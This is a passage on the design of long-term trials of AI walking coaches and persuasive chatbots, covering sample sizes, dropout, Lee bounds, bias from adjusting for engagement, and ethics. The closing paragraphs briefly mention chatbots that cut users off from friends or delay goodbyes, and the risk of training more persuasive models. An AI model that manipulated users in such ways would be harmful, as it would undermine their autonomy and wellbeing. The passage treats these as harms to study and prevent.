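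Asking participants about their goals at the start also keeps researchers from counting a behaviour change as a success when it doesn't meet those goals. For example, a participant may want to walk with her grandson without knee pain. If a coach gets her to 12,000 steps a day but gives her a sore knee, she hasn't met her goal, even though her step count has risen. Researchers need to record the goal before her first conversation with the coach, because a persuasive coach may change what she says she wants.

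### Why follow-ups need large samples

Suppose the outcome is whether people walk to work at least once a week. The number of people needed in each group is roughly:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the share of the control group that acts, and p₂ is the share of the coached group that does. The number 7.85 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real (80% power), with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm if it is not.

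If 20% of the control group and 40% of the coached group walk to work, the formula gives about 80 people per group. After ten months, 14% of the AI's effect on political attitudes remained. Nobody knows whether effects on behaviour fade at the same rate, but 14% is a reasonable figure for planning. If that share of the coaching effect remains at follow-up, the difference between the groups is 2.8 percentage points, and the trial needs about 3,400 people per group. If only 70% return for the follow-up, it has to recruit about 4,800 per group.

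A trial with 80 people per group would detect the remaining effect only about 7% of the time, even if everyone returned. The effect would usually no longer be statistically significant, and readers might wrongly conclude that it had disappeared.

Step counts carry more information than a yes-or-no outcome. If daily steps have a standard deviation of 3,000, detecting the lasting difference of 250 steps in the invented trial takes about 2,260 people per group. People who walk a lot usually continue to do so, so adjusting for steps before the trial reduces the number needed. If steps before the trial and later steps have a correlation of 0.7, each group needs about 1,150 people. With 30% dropout, the six groups would need about 9,900 recruits in total.

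Finding out whether adaptation adds 50 lasting steps would take about 41,000 recruits per group, even with that adjustment. A university could hardly afford this, but a company with millions of users might be able to recruit that many. A smaller trial could put more people in the withdrawal groups, but it would not settle whether adaptation adds those steps.

### How much could missing people change the result?

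In this invented follow-up, each group began with 1,000 people, and more of the coached group dropped out:

| | Returned | Still walking to work | Share of those who returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coach withdrawn | 700 | 210 | 30% |
| Control withdrawn | 800 | 200 | 25% |

The apparent effect is 5 percentage points. The most cautious approach is to consider every possible outcome for the missing people. If none of the 300 missing from the coached group walk to work and all 200 missing from the control group do, the shares walking are 21% and 40%, and the effect is −19 points. In the opposite case, the shares are 51% and 20% and the effect is +31 points, which makes the range too wide to be useful.

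Lee bounds, a method named after the economist David Lee, narrow it with one assumption. Suppose that coaching made some people drop out but made nobody stay who would otherwise have left. About 100 of the 800 people who returned in the control group would then have dropped out if they had been coached, and the analysis removes them to make the groups comparable. Nobody knows which 100 they are, so it tries both extremes:

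- If all 100 walk to work, 100 of the remaining 700 do, or 14.3%, and the effect is 15.7 points.
- If none of them do, 200 of the remaining 700 do, or 28.6%, and the effect is 1.4 points.

The effect is positive in both cases but could be very small, and this range does not account for the usual margin of error. The result applies only to people who would have returned whichever group they were in.

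In two of the studies in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, dropout before the first measurement differed between the groups. The AI's advantage stayed above zero even at the lower bound, but only about 5% of people had dropped out. Long trials lose more people. In the completed trials that Egesa and colleagues reviewed, median dropout was 11.3% in the first stage and 17.5% in the second. A step counter that sends its data automatically should lose fewer people than a survey.

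### Adjusting for engagement

Analysts often want to compare only the people who used each version properly, or to adjust for minutes of use. Either approach can create an apparent effect where none exists. Suppose an adaptive coach and a fixed coach each have 1,000 users, half of them keen walkers, and neither coach changes how much anyone walks. Among the keen walkers, 50% reach their goal, compared with 10% of the rest. Both coaches engage 80% of the keen walkers, but the adaptive coach engages 60% of the rest and the fixed coach only 20%.

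| | Fixed coach | Adaptive coach |
|---|---|---|
| Engaged users who reach their goal | 210 of 500 (42%) | 230 of 700 (33%) |
| Other users who reach their goal | 90 of 500 (18%) | 70 of 300 (23%) |
| Everyone who reaches their goal | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 300 of 1,000 (30%) |

The adaptive coach looks 9 points worse among engaged users and 5 points better among the others, but only because the coaches engaged different kinds of people. An intention-to-treat analysis, which compares everyone assigned to each coach, correctly shows no difference.

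Grouping participants by information collected before randomisation avoids the problem. For example, researchers could compare the coaches among people who said at the start that they were keen to walk, because no coach could have influenced that answer.

### Practical and ethical limits

The walking trial would take more than eight months, and the model behind the coach might change during that time. Simoes and colleagues kept the same version of their app throughout, but if a company freezes a chatbot for that long, the results may apply only to a product it no longer sells. If the coach keeps learning from its users, what it learns from one group can also change how it treats another. Sigerson and colleagues point out that keeping the groups' data apart may not solve this, since the coach in the trial may then differ from the one the company later launches. A workable compromise is to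 allow updates under rules written in advance, apply them to all groups at once, and record the dates, so that it is clear how the coach changed during the trial.

People who lose the coach can also ask another chatbot for a walking plan. The trial is still valid, but it then measures what people do without this coach rather than what they do without AI. Researchers can ask participants which other chatbots they use, but should not exclude those who found a replacement, for the same reason they should not select people by engagement.

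Consent can change behaviour too. Participants in the stealth experiment knew that they might encounter persuasive information, and Velez and colleagues give this as one reason why a company might achieve more than their chatbot did. In the walking trial, people would have to agree that the coach might disappear after eight weeks. Some might write down its advice beforehand, which could make the effect last longer than it would after an unexpected shutdown. The comparison would still be fair because all the groups would get the same information.

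Velez and colleagues also built a system that alerted them at once to unsafe conversations. A trial lasting months needs something similar, along with rules for stopping early. Releasing the data can also be dangerous. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* withholds most of its transcripts, partly to protect personal data and partly because transcripts labelled with their persuasive effect could help someone train a more persuasive model. Withholding them makes the work harder for others to check.

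No ethics committee should let researchers assign people to spend six months with a chatbot that tries to cut them off from their friends. Holdouts can also cause less obvious harm. In the Facebook test that weakened penalties for clickbait, a random group of users had weaker protection for two years. A safer approach is to remove a suspect feature, such as messages that delay a goodbye, for a random group of people who already use the product. This adds no new risk for them and can show whether they are better off without the feature. It can't show how the feature affected people who have already left, or whether the harm to those who stayed will ever fully reverse.
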